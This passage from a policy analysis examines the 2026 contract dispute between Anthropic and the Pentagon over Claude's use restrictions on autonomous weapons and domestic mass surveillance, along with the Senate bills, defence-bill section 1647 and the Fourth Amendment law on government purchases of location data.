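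Even by Michael's account, Anthropic gave way on the drones and was also amenable on Golden Dome. So these scenarios are poor evidence that Anthropic would have left a base undefended, and better evidence that the Pentagon would have had to clear each new case with a supplier.

"Lawful" is also vague, and officers already have to interpret the law of armed conflict under pressure. But they are advised by the military's own lawyers, who can see the classified facts. A question about what a contract means also involves the supplier, who may not be cleared to know what the operation is. I think this is a real drawback of the exceptions, whatever their merits.

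Stanciuc reported that the D.C. Circuit's opinion mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way. Amodei had said publicly in February that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

### Dependence on one supplier

Events after 3 January, when US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, help explain the hurry. Palantir supported the raid, and its software included Claude. Afterwards someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic says the conversation was routine and that it raised no objection.

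Michael said on the All-In podcast in March that his reaction was to wonder what would happen if the software went down, or if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one", Ma reported. He took the problem to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they had no alternative to Claude for classified work. A department with only one supplier has nowhere else to take work that the supplier forbids. The America First Policy Institute argued that a supplier's power to withhold its product or attach conditions to it is an operational risk even when the supplier means no harm.

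All of this is a good reason to find a second supplier but a weaker reason to change the first one's terms, because a model sold for any lawful use can still break down or refuse a request. Hegseth's directive had already ordered a more direct remedy by requiring systems in which the department could quickly swap one component for another. Michael also began bringing in OpenAI and xAI, and was trying to add Google. Insiders told Axios in March that rival models could need months to come close to Claude for warfare, but by September most of the classified work had moved.

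Michael answered that a backup has to be able to do the same jobs. He told All-In that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". If one model is barred from helping with surveillance and its replacement is barred from helping with targeting, neither can fully replace the other, and planners have to keep track of each model's restrictions. CDR Salamander, who served at the coalition headquarters in Kabul, compared this to the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan, under which a district might have 2,500 soldiers on paper but only 100 who were allowed to fight.

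This is probably the Pentagon's best argument for a common rule, and it holds even if the Pentagon trusts Anthropic. But it does not show what the rule should be, because the Pentagon could have made its terms just as uniform by writing the two exceptions into every supplier's contract.

The Pentagon also accepted somewhat different terms from different companies. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" but negotiated the right to build in technical guardrails based on its own safety principles, according to The Decoder. Such a guardrail might refuse a request during an operation, which is what Michael said he feared after the Maduro raid. The Pentagon could reply that its engineers can test a guardrail before they rely on it, and that OpenAI had at least conceded the principle of allowing all lawful uses. That reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the principle mattered to the Pentagon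 at least as much as the risk of a refusal.

### Terms the Pentagon had accepted before

In August Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying of where a plane flies, "We decide that when we buy a plane from Boeing or Lockheed". But software companies usually license their products instead of selling them outright, and customers routinely accept conditions on use. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions from the start, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not regarded them as a sign of a security risk before it acted against the company. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the conditions had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

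Michael told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on planning missile strikes and bombing raids. He thought the Biden officials who signed the first agreements had been "asleep at the wheel".

The first agreements date from the Biden administration, but Hegseth was already secretary in 2025 when the Pentagon started using Claude Gov and awarded Anthropic a contract directly. The 25 pages are also a better reason for opening the talks than for ending them. A military customer could fairly call a ban on planning air strikes absurd, but only the two exceptions were left by the time of the ultimatum.

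The Pentagon's change of plans is a stronger answer than blaming Biden. A restriction on autonomous weapons does not affect staff who use a model to analyse intelligence reports, but Hegseth's directive launched a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department's earlier silence therefore shows only that the restrictions had not yet interfered with its work.

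### Michael's later account and his shares

By August, Michael's account was harsher. He said Anthropic had helped write Biden's executive order on AI and had been "anointed as a winner". He said that when he objected to the company's terms, it appealed to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, and he answered, "What about our Constitution?" He also said Hegseth issued the ultimatum because the Pentagon depended on one supplier and needed time to bring in others.

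Parts of this account do not match the documents. Michael said Hegseth gave Anthropic a week, but it was three days. He also said Anthropic announced that Thursday that it was "pulling out", and that the announcement insulted Trump, Elon Musk and Sam Altman and said nothing about policy. Amodei's statement that day gave his reasons for both exceptions, offered to keep supplying the Pentagon and contained no such insults. Michael may have been confusing it with Amodei's angry memo to his staff.

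Michael's investments are another reason for caution. Gizmodo, citing an investigation by The Lever, reported that he disclosed "vested and unvested stock" in Perplexity, an Anthropic competitor, when he took office. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026), which carried The Lever's findings, described a multimillion-dollar stake in a competitor. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, his xAI shares were worth about $1 million at the start of his tenure, and he made $24 million by selling them. The Pentagon maintains that he followed the rules, and Michael said in March that he was "not biased" and wanted every company's models.

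Michael's conflict of interest looks serious because xAI accepted the clause and stood to gain from Anthropic's removal, although he could not have profited from any contract xAI won after he sold his shares. The conflict does not refute the arguments for the clause, which Hegseth ordered for all suppliers and which people with no shares in xAI also defended. It matters more where the case depends on Michael's word, as with the phone call that Amodei supposedly suggested in the middle of a missile attack.

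## Anthropic's case for two exceptions

In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei gave two reasons for refusing the clause. He wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that some uses are "simply outside the bounds" of what current technology can do safely and reliably. The first reason, unlike the second, would apply even if the model worked perfectly.

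The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised both exceptions as conclusions that Anthropic had drawn from training and testing Claude. That summary fits the weapons exception well but leaves out most of what Amodei said about surveillance.

### Weapons that are not ready

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are "not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted.

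Amodei gave more detail in an interview the next evening (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He was concerned about a weapon shooting a civilian, firing on its own side, or lacking the judgement a soldier would show. Anthropic had proposed building prototypes in a sandbox (a closed test environment), but by his account the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

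If reliability were the only problem, the exception for fully autonomous weapons would lapse once a later version of Claude could tell a combatant from a civilian at least as well as trained troops do. Under a copy of Amodei's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called quinn described the reliability objection as "not wrong but early". Quinn worried that some Anthropic employees and outside supporters had not noticed how much Anthropic conceded by making it. Amodei more or less confirmed this reading when he told CBS News that Anthropic was "not categorically against" such weapons.

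Amodei also had a second objection to autonomous weapons, which better models would not remove. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that his main fear was having too few "fingers on the button". A ruler who wants to turn an army on the population needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse, whereas a drone army might need only a handful of operators. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) also treats the human in the kill chain as a partial protection for democracy, regardless of how well the machine aims.

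More reliable drones could even make this problem worse, since such a ruler would want drones that never misfire and always obey. Amodei gave CBS News the example of ten million drones coordinated by one person or a small group, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no".

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that a court or legal review panel might control an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, or that developers might train the weapons themselves to respond to legitimate oversight. He also wanted a ban on using such weapons inside the United States, including by the police, though he accepted there was a case for using them against foreign enemies. So the weapons exception could still end one day, but that would take new rules as well as better models. The Pentagon could have helped improve the models, but it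 could not have put a judge in charge of an off switch by itself.

The February statement mentions oversight only briefly, after the point about reliability. A reader who had not seen the January essay would probably have thought Anthropic was closer to lifting the weapons exception than it was.

### Surveillance that works

Amodei's public argument against mass surveillance assumed that the technology would work. He called AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans "incompatible with democratic values" and wrote that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up. He noted that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged that buying Americans' data without a warrant raised privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

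According to the January essay, the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation held in public. Until recently there was little point in doing so, because nobody could have listened to it all. An AI system could transcribe the recordings, interpret them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei told CBS News that analysing purchased data in bulk was also legal all along, but "just never useful before the era of AI".

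According to this argument, Americans had some of their privacy because reading so much material took so much work. AI removes that work, so Anthropic would have no reason to drop this exception as models improve.

If Congress prohibited agencies from buying and analysing Americans' data in bulk, the exception would add much less to what the law already forbids. The case for it would be harder to make if Congress debated mass surveillance and voted to allow it, because nobody could then say that lawmakers had failed to anticipate the technology. Amodei could still object on principle, since he told CBS News that domestic mass surveillance is an abuse of authority "even where it's technically legal". In the January essay he called it "entirely illegitimate" and proposed as a general rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our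 autocratic adversaries".

He also thought the country would lose little if Anthropic refused this use. Fully autonomous weapons might be necessary if China or Russia had them, he said, but mass surveillance of Americans does nothing to help the United States keep up with its adversaries. This overstates the point a little, because foreign agents operate in the country and bulk data might help to find them. However, the exception still allowed counterintelligence and surveillance of named suspects, which cover much of the work of finding such agents.

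### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei told CBS News that, with most of its other restrictions gone, Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of what the Pentagon wanted to do. That figure and his claim that the two remaining limits had not hindered anyone can only be impressions, because Anthropic could not see how many officers had given up on a use without telling the company.

The claim that Anthropic never opposed a particular operation has better support. Michael complained in his memo that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, but he did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. The district court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the 27 February announcements that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March that the exceptions concerned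 "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic, like any supplier, was free to turn down work. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want", he told CBS News. A company may decline a contract even for a bad reason, so this defence doesn't depend on his being right about weapons or surveillance, and it can't show that the two exceptions were wise.

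Amodei knew that changing suppliers would hurt the Pentagon. Officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six months, twelve months or longer. He had offered a handover to limit the disruption, and on 5 March he added that Anthropic would supply its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted.

### "Unelected tech executives"

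Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Stratechery agreed and saw only two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic would leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gruber (2026) replied that Congress had been absent from the whole affair. Congress had not voted for the Pentagon's position on these two uses either, although Hegseth answers to an elected president.

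Amodei conceded part of the objection. He told CBS News that it was "not tenable" in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to argue over such limits, and that Congress should settle them. His January essay also lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse powerful AI, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

The objection is much stronger against the surveillance exception than against the weapons exception. Manufacturers routinely say what their products can't safely do, and Amodei claimed that Anthropic was "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". When his interviewer raised the comparison with Boeing that Michael would use in August, he answered that generals understand aircraft, while AI is new and changing fast. This argument does little to support the surveillance exception. Anthropic may know better than anyone what Claude can infer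 from a million phone records, but that gives it no special authority on what a free country's government should be allowed to infer. On surveillance, Amodei was making a political judgement, as any citizen may, but from an unusually powerful position.

Even on reliability, others besides Anthropic can judge Claude. The district court found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that Anthropic does not supervise the tests. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that relying on AI companies' own accounts of their risks is a conflict of interest and that she wanted independent assessments. Her criticism concerned all the big AI companies' military contracts, but it applies to Anthropic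 when Anthropic says what Claude is fit for.

Wiblin defended people who supported Anthropic even though they generally want elected governments to make such decisions. He argued that they can prefer one process as a rule and still take into account that it would produce a harmful result in this case. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but leaves open how harmful a result must be before a company should act on its own view. Amodei offered no general test beyond insisting that his exceptions were few and narrow.

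### Where the lines fall

Another complaint is that Amodei drew his lines in odd places. PabloAMC, a forum commenter who is not American, asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was "just fine". The February statement supports lawful foreign intelligence work and puts no limit on its scale.

One reason for the difference is that Amodei's greatest fear about democratic governments was that they would use AI to repress their own people or keep themselves in power, and the US government has far more power over a teacher in Ohio than over one in Portugal. But this does not fully answer PabloAMC, who thought that liberal democracies should oppose mass surveillance in general. Amodei himself wrote in January that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. If so, it is hard to see why the victim's nationality should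 matter so much. The narrower line makes more sense if it was the most Anthropic thought it could ask of an American military customer.

The list of exceptions is also shorter than the essay would suggest. In the essay, Amodei discussed four dangerous uses of AI: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making. He drew "bright red lines" around mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and said the other two were harder because they had legitimate uses. By February he was insisting on an exception for autonomous weapons, one of the harder cases, but not for propaganda. He may have thought the Pentagon was unlikely to use Claude for propaganda at home, but he did not explain the choice in either text.

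The line between partly and fully autonomous weapons is easier to defend on grounds of reliability, because a person who approves each attack can catch some of the model's mistakes. How many they catch depends on how much time and information they have. An officer who approves a hundred suggested targets in an hour may catch very few, yet the exception for fully autonomous weapons would not cover those strikes. The line holds up better as a rule about power, since even a hurried officer can refuse an order.

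### Publicity

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations. Other critics had already questioned Amodei's motives over the January essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition and others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

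Anthropic gained some admirers. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the February statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle". More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the company, which probably helped its reputation among the engineers these firms compete to hire.

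The order of events counts against publicity as the original motive. Both limits were in the terms for defence users before the dispute, and Amodei defended them to Michael in private in December, weeks before the press took an interest. A competitive motive fits the events even worse, because refusing the clause opened Anthropic's place on the classified networks to its rivals.

Anthropic was also taking a serious financial risk, because Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement. The company later told the court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Amodei had told CBS News that the effect would be "fairly small", but he was talking about the narrower ban that he believed the law allowed. Wanting good publicity would not make his arguments wrong, and the district court treated his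 public statements as protected speech on a matter of public concern.

### Critics who wanted Anthropic to refuse more

Some critics thought Anthropic was already far too close to the military. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) mocked the conciliatory tone of Amodei's 5 March statement. In it, he wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences", days after the department moved to blacklist the company.

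The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. In the July 2025 agreements, Anthropic and its three competitors agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". The contracts list autonomous systems among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies the military use of big data, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits the companies said they had placed on the Pentagon.

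Her point about autonomous systems is weaker than it looks, at least as applied to Anthropic. "Autonomous systems" can include supply drones and partly autonomous weapons, and Amodei offered to help develop fully autonomous weapons. He never claimed to be keeping Claude out of war. In the January essay, he argued for arming democracies with AI because he saw no other way to stop autocracies that have it. Critics who reject that premise disagree with him on substance, but they can't fairly call him inconsistent.

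The war with Iran raises a harder problem. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". If officers approved the targets, this use was within Anthropic's terms. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike on the first day of the war that, according to The Intercept, killed 120 schoolchildren. He said he did not know. He also would have had no direct way of finding out if the Pentagon had used Claude for something he had ruled out.

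## The case for leaving the limits to Congress

Amodei told CBS News that Congress should eventually settle the limits on military AI. Michael also deferred to Congress, saying that it writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, quotes him objecting to a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Some law professors, civil liberties advocates and senators argued that Congress should legislate now, a position neither man had pressed in the talks. They said that neither a supplier's contract nor an official's reading of "lawful" should decide these questions.

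### What a contract cannot do

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the case in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), four days before Hegseth's ultimatum. He thought both sides had a point, since a company may refuse to sell and the government may buy elsewhere. But he objected to a defence secretary and a chief executive haggling over such rules, because the public has no say and any agreement lasts only as long as the company remains the supplier. He predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unrestricted AI from another company. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon a week later, although it kept some guardrails of its own.

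Rozenshtein also asked readers to imagine a more normal administration in 2029 whose AI supplier, perhaps xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who supported Anthropic would presumably want that president to be able to drop xAI. The example supports only the government's freedom to change suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed, but it also shows that use restrictions depend on the politics of whoever runs the company.

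In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the present system "regulation by contract" and explained why the agreements are weak even as contracts. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules and the statute on contract disputes. A company with one has only the remedies it negotiated. Under an ordinary federal contract, it would usually have to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. The company might be able to cancel, but by then the use it objected to would already have happened.

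A related weakness of an any-lawful-use clause is that the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so at the moment of use. The clause therefore protects people only as well as the underlying law does. Tillipman noted that the General Services Administration has proposed a similar term for civilian agencies.

She also pointed to how quickly OpenAI's terms changed. Within days of signing, after employees and users protested, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on social media that the agreement would include new language on surveillance. The public could not read the full agreement, and nobody outside the deal could enforce it, even if the change could be taken as a sign that public pressure works.

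The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital civil liberties group, wrote that without action from Congress, the job of protecting privacy had fallen largely to big technology companies, "something no one wants". It still defended Anthropic's right to insist on its own guardrails in the meantime. Rozenshtein put less hope in those guardrails because he thought Anthropic's stance could not constrain the government. People who want Congress to set the limits can therefore still support Anthropic for now, but they disagree about how much that support can achieve.

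### Six Senate bills

Congress did very little at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* complained that "some men in a room" were setting the terms for AI in war. It noted that by 27 February lawmakers had apparently contributed only a letter, in which four senior senators from both parties urged the two sides to keep talking.

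Bills followed from March. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them, all from the Senate:

- **AI Guardrails Act**, by Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to conduct domestic mass surveillance, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The secretary could waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than people doing similar work.
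- **Secure and Accountable Military AI Act**, by Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. It generally bars fully autonomous weapons but allows semi-autonomous systems for missile defence, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. For lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and other "high-consequence" uses, senior officials would have to approve the system and notify Congress.
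- **HALO Act**, by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. A designated commander would answer for each attack or class of attacks. The definition in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026) covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets unaided. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies targets by itself would seem to count.
- **Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act**, by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The official text from the U.S. Congress uses the narrower phrase "select and engage". Commanders would have to understand a weapon's operational context, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of targeting decisions.
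- **RAIDA Act**, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It concentrates on testing and certification. It exempts continuously supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided that Congress is told and does not object.
- **WARP Act**, by Kelly and Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the only Republican among the sponsors. The Pentagon would have to study how reliance on AI affects soldiers' skills.

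None of these proposals appears to have passed either chamber on its own. Slotkin's bill went to the Armed Services Committee on the day she introduced it and was still there in June, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Gillibrand had no co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy and authorises most of its spending. Most of these proposals were likely to succeed or fail as part of that bill.

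### Section 1647 of the defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) found that the main AI provision, section 1647, largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, does much less than adopt both of Anthropic's exceptions, although the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests that the committee had adopted both.

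Section 1647 would forbid the secretary to use AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. He also could not use it for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people in the United States, or for analysing information about them in ways the Constitution forbids. The section would also forbid him to let autonomous weapons apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

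The surveillance ban has an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". On the most natural reading, this turns the ban into an any-lawful-use clause. If current law lets an agency buy and analyse records without a warrant, the exception would seem to let it do the same with AI. Amodei's worry about purchased records would then remain, even though the ban applies regardless of where the data came from. A judge might look for a stricter reading, because courts are reluctant to treat a prohibition as having no effect. Another subsection makes that harder by stating that nothing in the section prevents "the lawful use of military capabilities".

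The second gap is that Section 1647 applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting, and expressly excludes everything else. It would not cover a model that sorts Americans' phone locations for an intelligence office. This may be a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the section requires privacy assessments for systems that handle personal data. As written, though, it leaves out nearly all the surveillance that Anthropic was worried about.

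Just Security called the committee's prohibitions stronger than Slotkin's because they drop her waiver. That is true of the weapons provisions, but Liang seems right that the committee's text on surveillance is less specific than the rival Democratic bills.

The weapons provisions have more substance. The Pentagon would have to review each covered system before development and again before fielding, test it in realistic conditions, and keep a record of failures and near misses. But the section does not ban fully autonomous weapons. It sets a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy", under which operators should be able to supervise or stop a weapon "when appropriate given system design". It also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but defines each level by how dangerous a malfunction would be, without stating how much a person must decide.

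Some of its exemptions bear on Michael's complaint that nobody could write the exceptions in advance. The review rules would not apply to operator-supervised systems that shoot at objects to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". That wording appears to cover both the drone swarm and the hypersonic missiles in his examples, if an operator is supervising. General language can therefore cover many emergencies without anyone having to call a supplier, and a contract could have used the same wording.

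Section 1637 would require the Pentagon to buy AI competitively and guard against being locked in to one supplier. Neither section settles whether a supplier may add its own restrictions, so the same dispute could recur even if the bill becomes law.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its own policy on autonomous weapons and set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. The House passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate did not have enough votes to begin debating its own version.

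In mid-October, the only Senate text was still the committee's version, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House-passed bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still featured material for the House floor debate, and no compromise text appears to have been published. Section 1647 therefore remains a proposal, and negotiators from the two chambers could still weaken or remove it.

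### Whether the two sides would accept a statute

Michael's argument from democracy commits him to obeying a new statute, but not to supporting one. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Parnell denied the department wanted mass surveillance and called the practice illegal. Both statements should make a statutory ban easy to accept. But Parnell offered them as reasons to trust the department with any lawful use, and he did not ask Congress to enact a ban.

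The administration has instead moved to revise its own rules. On 5 June, five days before the committee's vote, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, Liang reported. Vice President JD Vance had just told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". Americans for Responsible Innovation cited Vance in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which asked both armed services committees to guarantee human authority over lethal autonomous weapons. His advice is compatible with such a law but does not endorse one.

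Amodei's remark to CBS News was likewise a view about who should decide, not a promise to drop the two exceptions once Congress had acted. Section 1647 would give him part of what he wanted on weapons, including tests and a means of switching a system off. It is written as a temporary measure until the technology matures, which is close to his own argument about reliability. It does not contain the outside legal check or the domestic ban that he later proposed. The bill would give him almost no reason to change his position on surveillance, because he objected to what the law allows, which the bill would not alter.

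### Slow, secret and soon out of date

The most obvious objection is that Congress is slow, which Slotkin herself has acknowledged. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026), published in March, quotes her as saying that "Congress is behind". Hegseth's directive is almost eleven months old, and Congress has not passed a law in response. The usual reply is that Congress takes up a defence bill every year. LawAI, a legal research group, counts the bill among Congress's most powerful tools for AI policy, and notes that last year's act required a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Since the late 1970s the bill has become law on average 45 days into the fiscal year, which would have been mid-November. Delay is a good reason to keep contractual limits until Congress acts, as EFF wanted, but not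 to rely on them permanently.

The annual bill is also less open than its advocates suggest when they talk about democratic deliberation. The Senate committee considered it in closed session, so section 1647 was also the work of a small group meeting in private. But anyone can now read the text, and the legislators responsible for it have to face voters.

Secrecy is a bigger problem after a law passes. Much military AI runs on classified systems, and outsiders may never learn of a breach. Congress at least has committees that can receive classified reports, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Section 1647 would require annual reports until 2037 and, as far as practicable, records of how a weapon chose its targets. But it relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Liang says the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.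 It also gives private citizens no right to sue, so it would give the public little more power to enforce the limits than a contract does.

The last worry is that a statute will quickly become outdated. Precise rules about today's models could be useless in three years, so the committee used flexible words such as "appropriate" and "practicable". But the Pentagon will be the first to decide what those words mean, which was Tillipman's complaint about "lawful". Congress could reduce the problem by setting firm rules on the few things it is sure about, such as whether the military may analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk, and leaving test methods to regulations. The committee instead wrote pages of detail on testing and a single qualified sentence on surveillance.

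## What the law already forbids in domestic surveillance

If Parnell was right that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, Anthropic's surveillance exception added almost nothing. Amodei countered by pointing to the records that agencies buy.

Each man was right about part of the law. The United States has no general ban on mass surveillance. It has different rules for different ways of getting information, so an agency barred from obtaining a record one way can sometimes get it another way.

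John Peluso, a conservative policy analyst, came close to this view in his Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. He thought existing laws would already prohibit an American "datastate" like China's, though he did not say which ones. But he also thought AI analysis of purchased data gave Congress a reason to reconsider the rules. His example was a national register of gun owners, which many Americans regard as a violation of their rights. An agency could build one from purchased data without asking anyone to register a gun.

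### The Fourth Amendment

Under the Supreme Court's usual test, the government conducts a search for Fourth Amendment purposes when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause to conduct such a search for evidence of a crime.

In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give that information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it literally today, it would leave most of what people do on their phones unprotected, since nearly all of it passes through some company's servers.

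*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained mobile carriers' records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records gave a detailed picture of a person's life, reached back in time, and covered everyone, not only suspects. It added that people do not really choose to share their location with a carrier, because they can hardly live without a phone. The Court left open whether police could get fewer than seven days of records without a warrant.

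The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, the day before the Pentagon emails became public. The case arose from a bank robbery in Virginia. The police had a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the bank, and Google eventually gave them three names. The data came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though the police looked at only two hours of movements. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

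So if a Pentagon office ordered a technology company to hand over the movements of everyone in a city, the office would be conducting a search, which would very probably be unlawful without a warrant. Parnell's claim holds for surveillance of that kind, and is stronger now than when he made it. The ruling leaves some room for argument, because its warrant rule is written for officials seeking evidence of a crime, and intelligence agencies have long said their work is different.

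Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved a purchase, so it remains unclear whether the same protection applies when the government pays for the data. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) acknowledged that the Court had not addressed purchases but argued that it had laid a foundation for restricting them. If using an app does not entitle the government to the user's movements, they wrote, it makes little sense for protection to depend on whether the government paid. They thought the case for protection was even stronger when a flashlight or prayer app quietly sells its users' locations, because those users know even less about what is happening than Google's did.

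The government can reply that data brokers sell voluntarily, and that an agency is only buying what any advertiser could buy. Some users may also have agreed to the sale in an app's terms. Such terms could matter under the approach in Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion. He would have protected Chatrie's data as personal property, partly because Google, in its agreement, called it the user's information and promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. Under that approach, a user whose app reserved the right to sell location data would have a weaker claim.

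Supporters of the ruling still consider the question open. Don Bell of The Constitution Project, a civil liberties advocacy group, told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to outlaw buying such data without a warrant. Amodei's February statement described the agencies' practice accurately, but since June it has been safer to say that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has forbidden these purchases.

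### What the Pentagon has bought

The most detailed public account of the Pentagon's purchases in this dispute is a brief supporting Anthropic that two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, filed in the D.C. Circuit on 16 March. The brief, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), presents one side's case, and Laperruque was one of its lawyers, but its evidence on purchases comes largely from official letters and memoranda and from press investigations.

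Data brokers gather information from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, combine it into profiles of individuals, and sell access. The brief lists several Pentagon customers:

- **The Defense Intelligence Agency** acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database.
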